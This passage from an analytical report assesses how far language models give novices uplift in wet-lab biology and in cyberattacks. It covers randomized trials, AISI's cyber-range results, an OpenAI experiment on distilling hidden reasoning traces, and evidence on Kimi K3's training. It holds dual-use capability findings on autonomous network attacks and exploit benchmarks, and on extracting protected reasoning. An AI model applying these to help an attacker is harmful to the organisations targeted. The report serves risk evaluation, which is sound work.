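Tacit knowledge was also less of a barrier than the team had expected. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Some know-how considered tacit can therefore be learned from online videos, which leaves less for a model to add.

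### The computer-based trial

In the other trial, novices worked only on computers ("in silico") and did no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them difficult biology questions and coding tasks from eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

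Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with models and working with the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the long coding tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or with the internet alone. Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

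Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). These figures are odds ratios. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with models, rising from about 5% to over 17%. The two results agree. The odds of a correct answer are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers, so a share of 5% gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a share of 18%.

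The conversion matters when comparing the trials because the wet-lab figure of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. On that scale, the interval for the computer tasks is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the wet-lab interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the trials.

| Trial | Measure | Internet only (%) | With models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
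| Hong and colleagues | core sequence completed | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | cell culture completed | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | all task sets, adjusted accuracy | about 5 | over 17 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | long-form virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

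Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%.

#### Models without the novices

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. So novices missed much of the benefit the models could have given them, even on a written test where they could have copied the answers. One likely reason is that novices sometimes overrode correct answers, since those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

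Deferring to a model helps only when the model is right. On these questions the models were far more accurate than the novices, but in the wet-lab trial, deferring to them about DNA pieces would often have ruined an experiment. Participants were poor at telling when deferring would help. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

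Novices with models clearly beat the models alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the back-and-forth between person and model. But some participants found the exam's questions online, so the team stopped collecting data on it early, and the result may partly reflect contamination.

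#### No gain on long-form virology

The exception was the long-form virology problem, on which the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the published paper the task was based on. Finding that paper is normally the hard part, and the internet group already scored 58.2% with it. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves.

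It may also have mattered that the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants and that models sometimes refused to answer. But if the explanation is right, it suggests that models helped novices mainly by finding and combining information, so giving the control group a good document can remove most of the gain.

### Why both results can be right

The most direct difference is that a computer task requires only an answer, which a model can supply in full, while a laboratory task requires a living dish of cells or a correctly assembled piece of DNA. In the computer trial, four in five participants with models got direct answers to key questions from them. In the laboratory, a novice with a perfect plan can still fail to carry it out.

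A trial that measures only finished lab work can also miss real help with planning. Suppose 40% of novices get the plan right with the internet and 80% with a model, and 15% of people with a correct plan carry it out successfully. Then 6% of the internet group and 12% of the model group finish. The model doubles both rates, but a small trial would easily detect the 40-percentage-point difference in correct plans, while a trial with about 76 people per group would usually miss the 6-point difference in finished work.

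This can't be the whole explanation, because the models did not clearly improve the plans for DNA assembly either. The models of 2025 were better at answering biology exam questions than at analysing the specific sequences that participants gave them.

The internet was also a much stronger baseline in the laboratory than on specialist tests. Many online videos show people growing cells, and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Novices using the internet scored about 5% on specialist test questions, which have few ready answers online.

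The all-or-nothing scoring of the Virology Capabilities Test also accounts for part of the gap. If each question has five independent statements, as assumed earlier, a score of 5.1% would mean judging 55% of statements correctly, barely above chance, and a score of 27.7% would mean judging 77% correctly. The novices' accuracy on single statements would then have risen by a factor of about 1.4, even though their score rose more than fivefold.

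*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which discusses both trials, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The same seems to be true for professional scientists. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

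### What follows for distilled students

The wet-lab team chose its models because they did well on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and tests of DNA assembly. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing whether models with high knowledge scores make novices more capable. On average, the benefit was at most modest. A distilled student that only approaches those scores has not been shown to help novices at the bench, because the models it imitates were not clearly shown to help them either.

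Before the results came out, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Novices completed it less often than the panel predicted, and the model helped them less.

A student may help novices less than its teacher does, even when their test scores are close. The serious errors in the trial were wrong specifics, such as a particular sequence or reagent. In the experiment with invented facts, students learned to lay out the steps properly much more easily than they learned the values to put in them, and the medical student model's written reasoning got worse as its answers improved. A novice is unlikely to notice either problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models also handled poorly worded questions badly. A student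 trained only on answers to clear, expert-written questions may handle them even worse, though neither trial tested a student.

A user with some training would be better able to catch a student model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from models than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the replies. The wet-lab trial found no such pattern for growing cells, but nearly all its participants were beginners, so it was unlikely to detect one.

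The computer-based trial is less reassuring. Novices with models outperformed experts, and a model's score is a better guide to what its user can achieve when the task is done in writing or code. A distilled student that matched the models in that trial would probably raise novices' scores too. But both trials compared using models with using the internet without AI, so they don't measure how much more a new student would help than the open-weight models people can already download.

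### Newer models and later evidence

An obvious objection is that both trials are out of date, because they used models from 2025. The wet-lab trial also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They note that models trained for biology and connected to specialised software already make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and that people are becoming more used to working with AI.

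The best support for this reply comes from Rodriguez and colleagues. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, then better advice should help, and the old result is weak evidence of what a novice could do now. However, their evidence concerns the accuracy of the advice, and a written test cannot settle whether people who receive better advice finish more experiments. In November 2026 they still described such trials as future work.

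Results from developers' own trials have also shifted over time, although the trials differ too much for a strict comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI tested 100 people on written questions about creating biological threats and found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's later trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Uplift studies before Zhang and colleagues' own sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. The OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic trials all measured plans, not laboratory work.

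The age of the trials weakens any reassurance they offer about distilled student models as well as frontier models. A student trained on a 2026 teacher may get right what the best models of 2025 got wrong. But this does not make a higher benchmark score evidence of uplift. Frontier models already scored high in 2025, and researchers found the mistakes that mattered only by reading what novices had asked and what the models had told them.

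Forecasters judged that even a large gain for novices in the laboratory would raise the danger less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the companion study to the wet-lab trial, participants predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

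## From security quizzes to working exploitation

In computer security, a tester can have a model attempt a whole attack on a practice system and see whether it works. Getting comparable evidence in biology took 153 people and eight weeks in the wet-lab trial. Security therefore provides the most direct evidence on whether student models gain practical skill from a teacher's traces, although few studies have tested this.

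### Why security is easier to test than biology

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working way of misusing it. Both exist entirely inside computers, so a model with a command line can attempt every step itself, without materials, equipment or manual skill.

The result is also easy to check. A tester can put a secret string in a file that only an administrator should be able to read, and the model passes if it reports the string, so nobody has to judge whether its plan looks convincing. The graders of written chemistry procedures missed about half or more of the planted mistakes, but an exploit with a serious mistake doesn't work.

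Repeating the test is also cheap, because the tester can restore the practice system and start again. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

### From a quiz to a simulated network

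Security tests differ in how much of an attack the model has to do. In a quiz, it might have to identify which kind of system has a certain weakness. In an isolated challenge, it has to break into a single system. In a simulated network, it has to find its own way to a target, using what it finds in one system to get into another.

AISI calls its isolated challenges narrow cyber tasks. Its comparison of open and closed models used 70 of them, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. A pass shows that the model can do one practical thing when someone has already chosen the target and set up the problem.

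ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, focuses on building exploits. The model gets 41 known vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The hardest outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities on the way there, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so a model can earn a moderate score without producing a complete exploit.

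Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test whether a model can join many steps together. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on isolated challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulations, so performance on the two kinds of test did not improve at the same pace.

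The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that nobody intended to leave. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison. If the best performer on one simulated network can fail completely on a harder one, a quiz score is a much weaker basis for predicting either result.

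### Exact reasoning traces and exploit scores

In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal experiment testing whether a student model learns more about security from another model's exact reasoning traces than from summaries of them. The company shows its users only the summaries.

The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of one starting model on the teacher's work. One copy was trained on what an ordinary user sees, including the summaries, and the other on the exact traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test, with different inference budgets.

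The table gives the percentage scores that 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, took from OpenAI's chart. The largest budget was about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage of training | Inference budget | Student of summaries | Student of exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | largest | 26.2 | 36.0 |
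| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | largest | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces scored higher than the student trained on summaries on both tests, by 6 to 12 points before reinforcement learning and by 8 to 10 points after it. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning.

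Press accounts of the reversal differ. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted "at higher inference budgets". OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that it persisted only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better at smaller budgets. If OKdiario is right, the lead after reinforcement learning appears at only one budget setting for each test, so it is less secure than the headline scores suggest.

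Increasing the token budget from about 16,000 to 520,000 also raised the ExploitBench score by 8 points for the student trained on summaries and by 22 for the student trained on exact traces. The student trained on exact traces seems to have learned a better way to work through hard problems, but it probably needs a large budget to use it. Exact traces are long, so a student that imitates them may run out of tokens before it makes progress.

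The result at the largest budget matters more for judging danger, because an exploit can be tested in seconds and an attacker with an open-weight model can let it think for as long as the available computers allow. A tester who measured only quick answers would have concluded that exact traces made the student slightly worse.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment compares two kinds of distillation. It can't show how much distillation adds to a model that had none. If $s_{\text{start}}$ is the score of the starting model, the full gain from exact traces is

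$$s_{\text{exact}} - s_{\text{start}} = (s_{\text{exact}} - s_{\text{summary}}) + (s_{\text{summary}} - s_{\text{start}}).$$

In OpenAI's comparison, $s_{\text{exact}} - s_{\text{summary}}$ is 9.8 points on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning. The gain from training on summaries could still be large or close to zero.

Reinforcement learning contributed more to the final scores than the choice of traces did. At the largest budget, it raised the student trained on summaries by 12 points on ExploitBench and 29 on SEC-bench Pro, and the student trained on exact traces by 16 and 25. With the same reinforcement learning and no distillation, the starting model might therefore have closed part of the gap in scores with both students, but how much is unknown without that control.

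The gap is also small when counted in tasks. If ExploitBench weights its 41 tasks equally, 9.8 points equals full credit on about four tasks, and the 4.4 points by which the student trained on exact traces trailed at the small budget equals less than two. Because the score includes partial progress, the 9.8-point gap may not reflect any additional working exploits.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show that its hidden reasoning is worth protecting, and its results come from one starting model and one training procedure. The company plans to vary both, according to 日本時事新聞. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about practical skill than any of the security students' quiz results. In the Trend Micro study, the traces themselves added about two points to quiz scores. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that a student can learn something useful for attack from work on permitted, defensive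 tasks. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and argues that hiding exact traces therefore limits the transfer of offensive skill.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their assessment, published by CAISI (2026), compares it with the strongest American models and with China's GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

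| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing an exploit. The leading models scored a little over twice as much and completed 20 tasks. Because the score averages many graded stages, it understates the gap in complete exploits, which are what give an attacker control. For the same reason, the 36.0% that OpenAI's student scored on ExploitBench does not show that it could write a working exploit.

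Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the whole attack. CAISI concludes that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

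Small differences in reliability at each step add up, as they do in a written laboratory procedure. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished one run in ten would get each step right about 93% of the time, and a model that finished seven in ten would do so about 99% of the time. But the steps vary in difficulty. In AISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

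On a practice network, an attacker could try again after a failure. At a true success rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^n$, or 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

Separate tests in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* support this account. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable on long, multi-step attacks than the open-weight models it had tested before. Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered when an approach failed. But it produced no verified solution on FrontierCyber, a harder set of tasks. It seems better at persisting through a long sequence of ordinary steps than at creating a difficult exploit.

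#### Which comparison measures the danger

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Public users face those safeguards, so the 76.2% score overstates what an ordinary attacker can get from a closed model. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The gap to the American models therefore shows how far Kimi K3 is from the frontier. Its marginal uplift is closer to its increase over GLM-5.2, which was 7.8 points on ExploitBench and six steps on The Last Ones. An attacker who could already download GLM-5.2 gained a better assistant for long attacks but, on this evidence, still not one that can produce a complete V8 exploit.

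### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3's weak exploit scores

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, an Anthropic model, though China's Ministry of Commerce rejects such accusations. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who collected Claude's replies would get plenty of data on general knowledge, programming and tool use, but very little on exploitation. A model trained on those replies would match Claude on ordinary tests without learning the skills the classifiers had kept out of the data.

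The mechanism is plausible and is consistent with the earlier finding that a student model learns most reliably what its traces repeat most often. But it holds only if Moonshot distilled Claude, which nobody has publicly established, and if the missing data caused the weakness, which no experiment has tested.

#### Evidence about Kimi K3's training

The most specific public evidence is a similarity between Kimi K3's reasoning and that of closed models. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk recovered hidden reasoning from closed models and gave 90 questions to each of several open-weight models. The Indian Express reports that when they prompted Kimi K3 with the first few words of a closed model's trace, it continued, for certain prompts, in a way strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither a DeepSeek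 model nor Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, resembled Claude in this way.

The contrast with the other open-weight models makes coincidence less likely, but the researchers acknowledge that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Models from different developers can acquire similar reasoning styles by training on similar tasks, and text written by closed models has spread widely enough to enter a training set without anyone deliberately collecting it. Similarity in style would also reveal little about how much ability a student had gained.

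OpenAI also alleges distillation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The company attributes a central part of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario. The timing limits how much the campaign could have contributed to Kimi K3, which came out about two weeks after the first activity. 日本時事新聞 reports that the heaviest traffic came on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after the release. Anything the campaign obtained would have been more useful for a later model, although earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

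#### Other explanations

The usual lag between open-weight and closed models may be enough to explain the weak exploit scores. AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks in its comparison of open and closed models. A model released in mid-July would be expected to match closed models from between mid-December and mid-March. In April, just after that period, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has observed. Kimi K3 would look weak beside them even if Moonshot had never used another company's outputs. The Decoder notes that the new results fit this pattern.

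The general scores may also make Kimi K3 look closer to the best models than it is. A weaker model can come within a few points of the leaders on a benchmark they have nearly mastered, but ExploitBench leaves even the leaders room to improve, so differences in ability are easier to see. Moonshot could also have given exploit tasks little weight in its own reinforcement learning, or lacked the computing power for it. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, offers some precedent. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics.

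OpenAI's experiment also counts slightly against The Decoder's suggestion. Its students learned from programming and defensive security work, and the one trained on exact traces still came out ahead on exploit tests at the largest budget. Training data without attack requests can evidently teach something useful for attack. But defensive security work is closer to exploitation than the general material The Decoder has in mind.

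These explanations are compatible, and the published results don't show which matters most. Only Moonshot could compare Kimi K3 with a version trained without the disputed data.

From Kimi K3's competitive scores on general benchmarks alone, a reader would have expected it to finish some of the 41 exploits, but it finished none. It did complete a 32-step network attack, which a reader might not have expected from the exploit results alone. Whatever caused the contrast between its general and exploit scores, general scores are a poor basis for estimating exploitation in either direction, especially after distillation, which can raise only the tested skills.

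### How far open models trail on practical tasks

AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months by finding the closed model that each open model performed most like and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

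Two models that do equally well on isolated challenges can differ a great deal in a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable on narrow tasks to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. But on The Last Ones, which tests a long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months before V4-Pro and which was already behind the frontier at the time.

AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. When a run stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. This matters for forecasting because, if planning is the obstacle, general improvements in tool use could raise an open model's attack ability without new security training.

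The estimated four-to-seven-month gap may be slightly too long, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. AISI also cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

Lower prices narrow the practical gap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with either Claude model. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated runs help most when a model sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 did, and much less when every run stalls at the same step.

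A more recent comparison suggests a smaller gap. In November 2026, Vals, a company that tests AI models, ran models on two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model could enter through a public website, and in the other it had to go through one company's network to reach another's. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak. The Geek, a Russian technology site, describes Daybreak as OpenAI's most advanced model for cyber work, available only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Vals researcher Nikil Ravi said that open models were beginning to catch up with the best closed ones.

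The Vals result deserves less weight than AISI's until more details are public. The Geek's account gives neither the number of runs nor the version of DeepSeek. The share of tasks completed can also hide the kind of difference that appeared on ExploitBench, where a model earned a third of the credit without finishing an exploit. The test did not examine distillation, so a small gap between DeepSeek and Daybreak does not show how DeepSeek acquired its skill.

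OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI believes comparable cyber capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

### What the practice networks leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also contains a route that is certain to work. All of these features make the attack easier than it would be on a well-run company's network.

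As a rough calculation, suppose that a network's defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps. Even with a perfect plan, the attacker would get through only 19% of the time ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). With a 1% chance per step, the figure would be 72%. The same model success rate on an undefended network can therefore translate into very different real-world risks, depending on how well the target network is defended.

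Zero Energy is closer to a defended company. It has automatic protection on its machines and stronger access controls, and people spent five months designing and securing it, according to Fakti.bg. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team watches the network or responds to an attack. AISI also had to turn off one of the built-in Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems had no patches from September 2026 or later. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

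Other omissions may make the practice networks harder to attack than real ones. Zero Energy has no real users, who might make mistakes, and none of the outdated equipment that accumulates in a large organisation. It also has no cloud services, which most companies now use and which could help either attackers or defenders. Real systems can be compromised too, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

The ranges measure what a model does alone. AISI did not measure how much its Zero Energy models could help a human attacker, and it noted that a person steering the model could improve the results. This matters most for weaker open-weight models. Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 on average, but an experienced user might work out why it had stalled and get it going again, so its unaided score probably understates what such a person could do with it.

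## What evidence would show that distillation raised dangerous capability

Outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3 without the disputed data, but they can train an open-weight model with and without a teacher's traces and compare the results. A careful comparison could show that distillation made the student more capable. Showing that it made people more dangerous would also require a trial with people and a check that they couldn't have got the same help from a model they already had.

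### Training the same student five ways

A before-and-after test shows that a student changed but not why. Almost any extra training can teach a model to follow an answer format, write longer answers or refuse less often, and each of these can raise its score. To find out what the teacher contributed, a tester needs several copies of one student, each trained on a different kind of text for the same number of tokens. The table shows such a design, with invented scores on harmless written troubleshooting problems.

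| What the copy trains on | Invented score (%) | Rival explanation that this copy tests |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 | the student could already do the task |
| its own outputs | 26 | training only taught it format, length and consistency |
| textbooks on the tested field | 29 | any text on the subject would have helped as much |
| the teacher's traces from an unrelated field | 31 | the teacher passed on general habits of reasoning |
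| the teacher's traces from the tested field | 38 | |

The last copy, trained on the teacher's relevant traces, gained 18 points over the untrained student. The textbook copy gained 9 points without a teacher, so half of the gain was available to anyone with textbooks. The other 9 points depended on the teacher, and most of them came from the subject of the traces, since the copy trained on unrelated traces scored 7 points below the last copy.

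The copy trained on its own outputs learns no outside facts, so its gain measures how much more consistently it uses what it already had. That gain can be sizeable. In *Beyond the Answer*, Qwen3-8B scored about 8 points higher on the trained task after training on its own unedited traces.

If the copy trained on unrelated traces did as well as the last copy, distillation would still have caused the gain, but the subject of the traces would not matter. A teacher's provider could then do little to protect a hazardous field by withholding answers about it.

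Kaunismaa and colleagues used controls of this kind to check that they needed a stronger model, and found that training data from more distant fields helped much less.

The five copies also have to take the test under equal conditions. Graders tend to reward long answers, so the answers should be of similar length. Either all the copies or none of them should be able to search the web. They should have the same inference budget, and the tester should repeat the comparison at several budgets, because in OpenAI's exact-trace study, which student did better depended on the budget. The training should also be repeated, because a 7-point lead is weak evidence if two runs of the same training differ by 5 points.

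The test problems should be new. People who have not seen the traces can write them after the training data is complete, ideally from unpublished work. Using harmless problems also keeps a change in refusals from being mistaken for a change in skill, since no copy has a reason to refuse them.

In cybersecurity, a tester can run the whole design on practice networks. It takes about 60 runs of each copy to distinguish one that succeeds in 10% of runs from one that succeeds in 30%, or 300 runs for all five copies. Even at $85 a run, the price of AISI's long Claude runs, the test would cost about $25,500. Biology has no equally cheap test of practical skill.

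### How much of the gap training closes

Testers often summarise these results as the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the student's initial gap to the teacher that training closes. With the invented scores and a teacher that scores 65%, the student recovers 18 of 45 points, or 40%. Measured from the textbook copy's score instead, the student recovers 9 of 36 points, or 25%. The second figure is the better estimate of what the teacher added, but testers who report only one figure will usually report the first.

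The measure comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023). In their version, the top score is that of the same strong model trained on correct answers, so it shows roughly what that model can reach. A teacher's score doesn't show what its student can reach. For example, one of IBM's security students recovered 174% of the gap to the model that wrote its training text.

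The ratio is unreliable when the two starting scores are close or in the wrong order. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that it is invalid when the weak model beats the model used as the upper bound. Even a small positive gap can distort averages. Suppose a student gains 4 points on a task where the teacher led by 2, and nothing on a task where the teacher led by 40. The ratios are 200% and 0%, which average to 100%, although the student gained only 4 points against a combined gap of 42.

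The uncertainty is also larger than it looks. If the invented scores came from 100 problems, the 18-point gain would have a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 30 points, so the share of the gap recovered could be anywhere from 13% to 67%, even if the 45-point gap were exact.

The share of the student-teacher gap that distillation closes doesn't measure danger, because a student can close 90% of the gap to a teacher that can't do the hazardous task either.

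#### A ten-step task

The answer also depends on whether the tester scores single steps or finished tasks. For example, a task might have ten independent steps that all have to be right, and the untrained student might get each step right 80% of the time, the distilled student 86% and the teacher 95%.

| | Each step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Student before | 80% | $0.80^{10} \approx 11\%$ |
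| Student after | 86% | $0.86^{10} \approx 22\%$ |
| Teacher | 95% | $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ |
| Gap recovered | 40% | 23% |

Distillation would close 40% of the gap between student and teacher if each correct step earned credit, but 23% if only fully completed tasks counted. To close 40% of the gap in completed tasks, the student would have to get each step right about 89% of the time, which would close nearly 60% of the per-step gap.

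The step score can also understate the student's gain. The share of tasks finished doubled from 11% to 22%, while the step score rose by only 6 points. A reader concerned about absolute risk may reasonably find the doubling more worrying than the 40%.

These figures also assume that nobody notices a failed step. Suppose the user can always tell when a step fails and can retry it once. If the chance of getting a step right on one attempt is $q$, it becomes $1-(1-q)^2$ with the retry. The untrained student then finishes 66% of tasks, the distilled student 82% and the teacher 98%. So a user who can spot errors finishes more tasks with the untrained student than a user who can't spot them finishes with the teacher. This is a good reason to test the student with the people who might use it.

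### A trial of a distilled student

A trial that isolated the effect of distillation would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the original student, and one with the internet and the distilled student. The gap between the distilled-student group and the internet-only group is the distilled student's total uplift. The gap between the two groups with models is the part that distillation caused.

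Some problems with trials of commercial chatbots would be milder in a trial of a distilled student. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One described a model that began refusing more requests while the team was preparing its experiment, because the provider had updated it. A tester who holds a student's weights can keep the student unchanged for the whole trial.

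The interviewees also worried that people work differently when they know they have AI help. A study can't hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, but it can give the original and distilled versions of the student model identical chat windows, so participants in those two groups need not know which version they have.

Keeping the internet group free of AI is harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial tools after hours. In the wet-lab trial, the team blocked AI tools on the supplied devices, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions. Participants given a weak student model would have an even stronger reason to look for a better model at home.

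#### Outcomes and stand-in tasks

The outcome should be one that can't be achieved just by writing fluently. For laboratory work, it should be a physical sample. In the wet-lab trial, two couriers collected the samples, and the team intermixed the two groups' samples before measuring them with instruments. For written work, the graders should be experts who don't know which group wrote what, because model graders miss too many errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a sound estimate of an effect "a credible answer to the wrong question" when the outcome is badly chosen.

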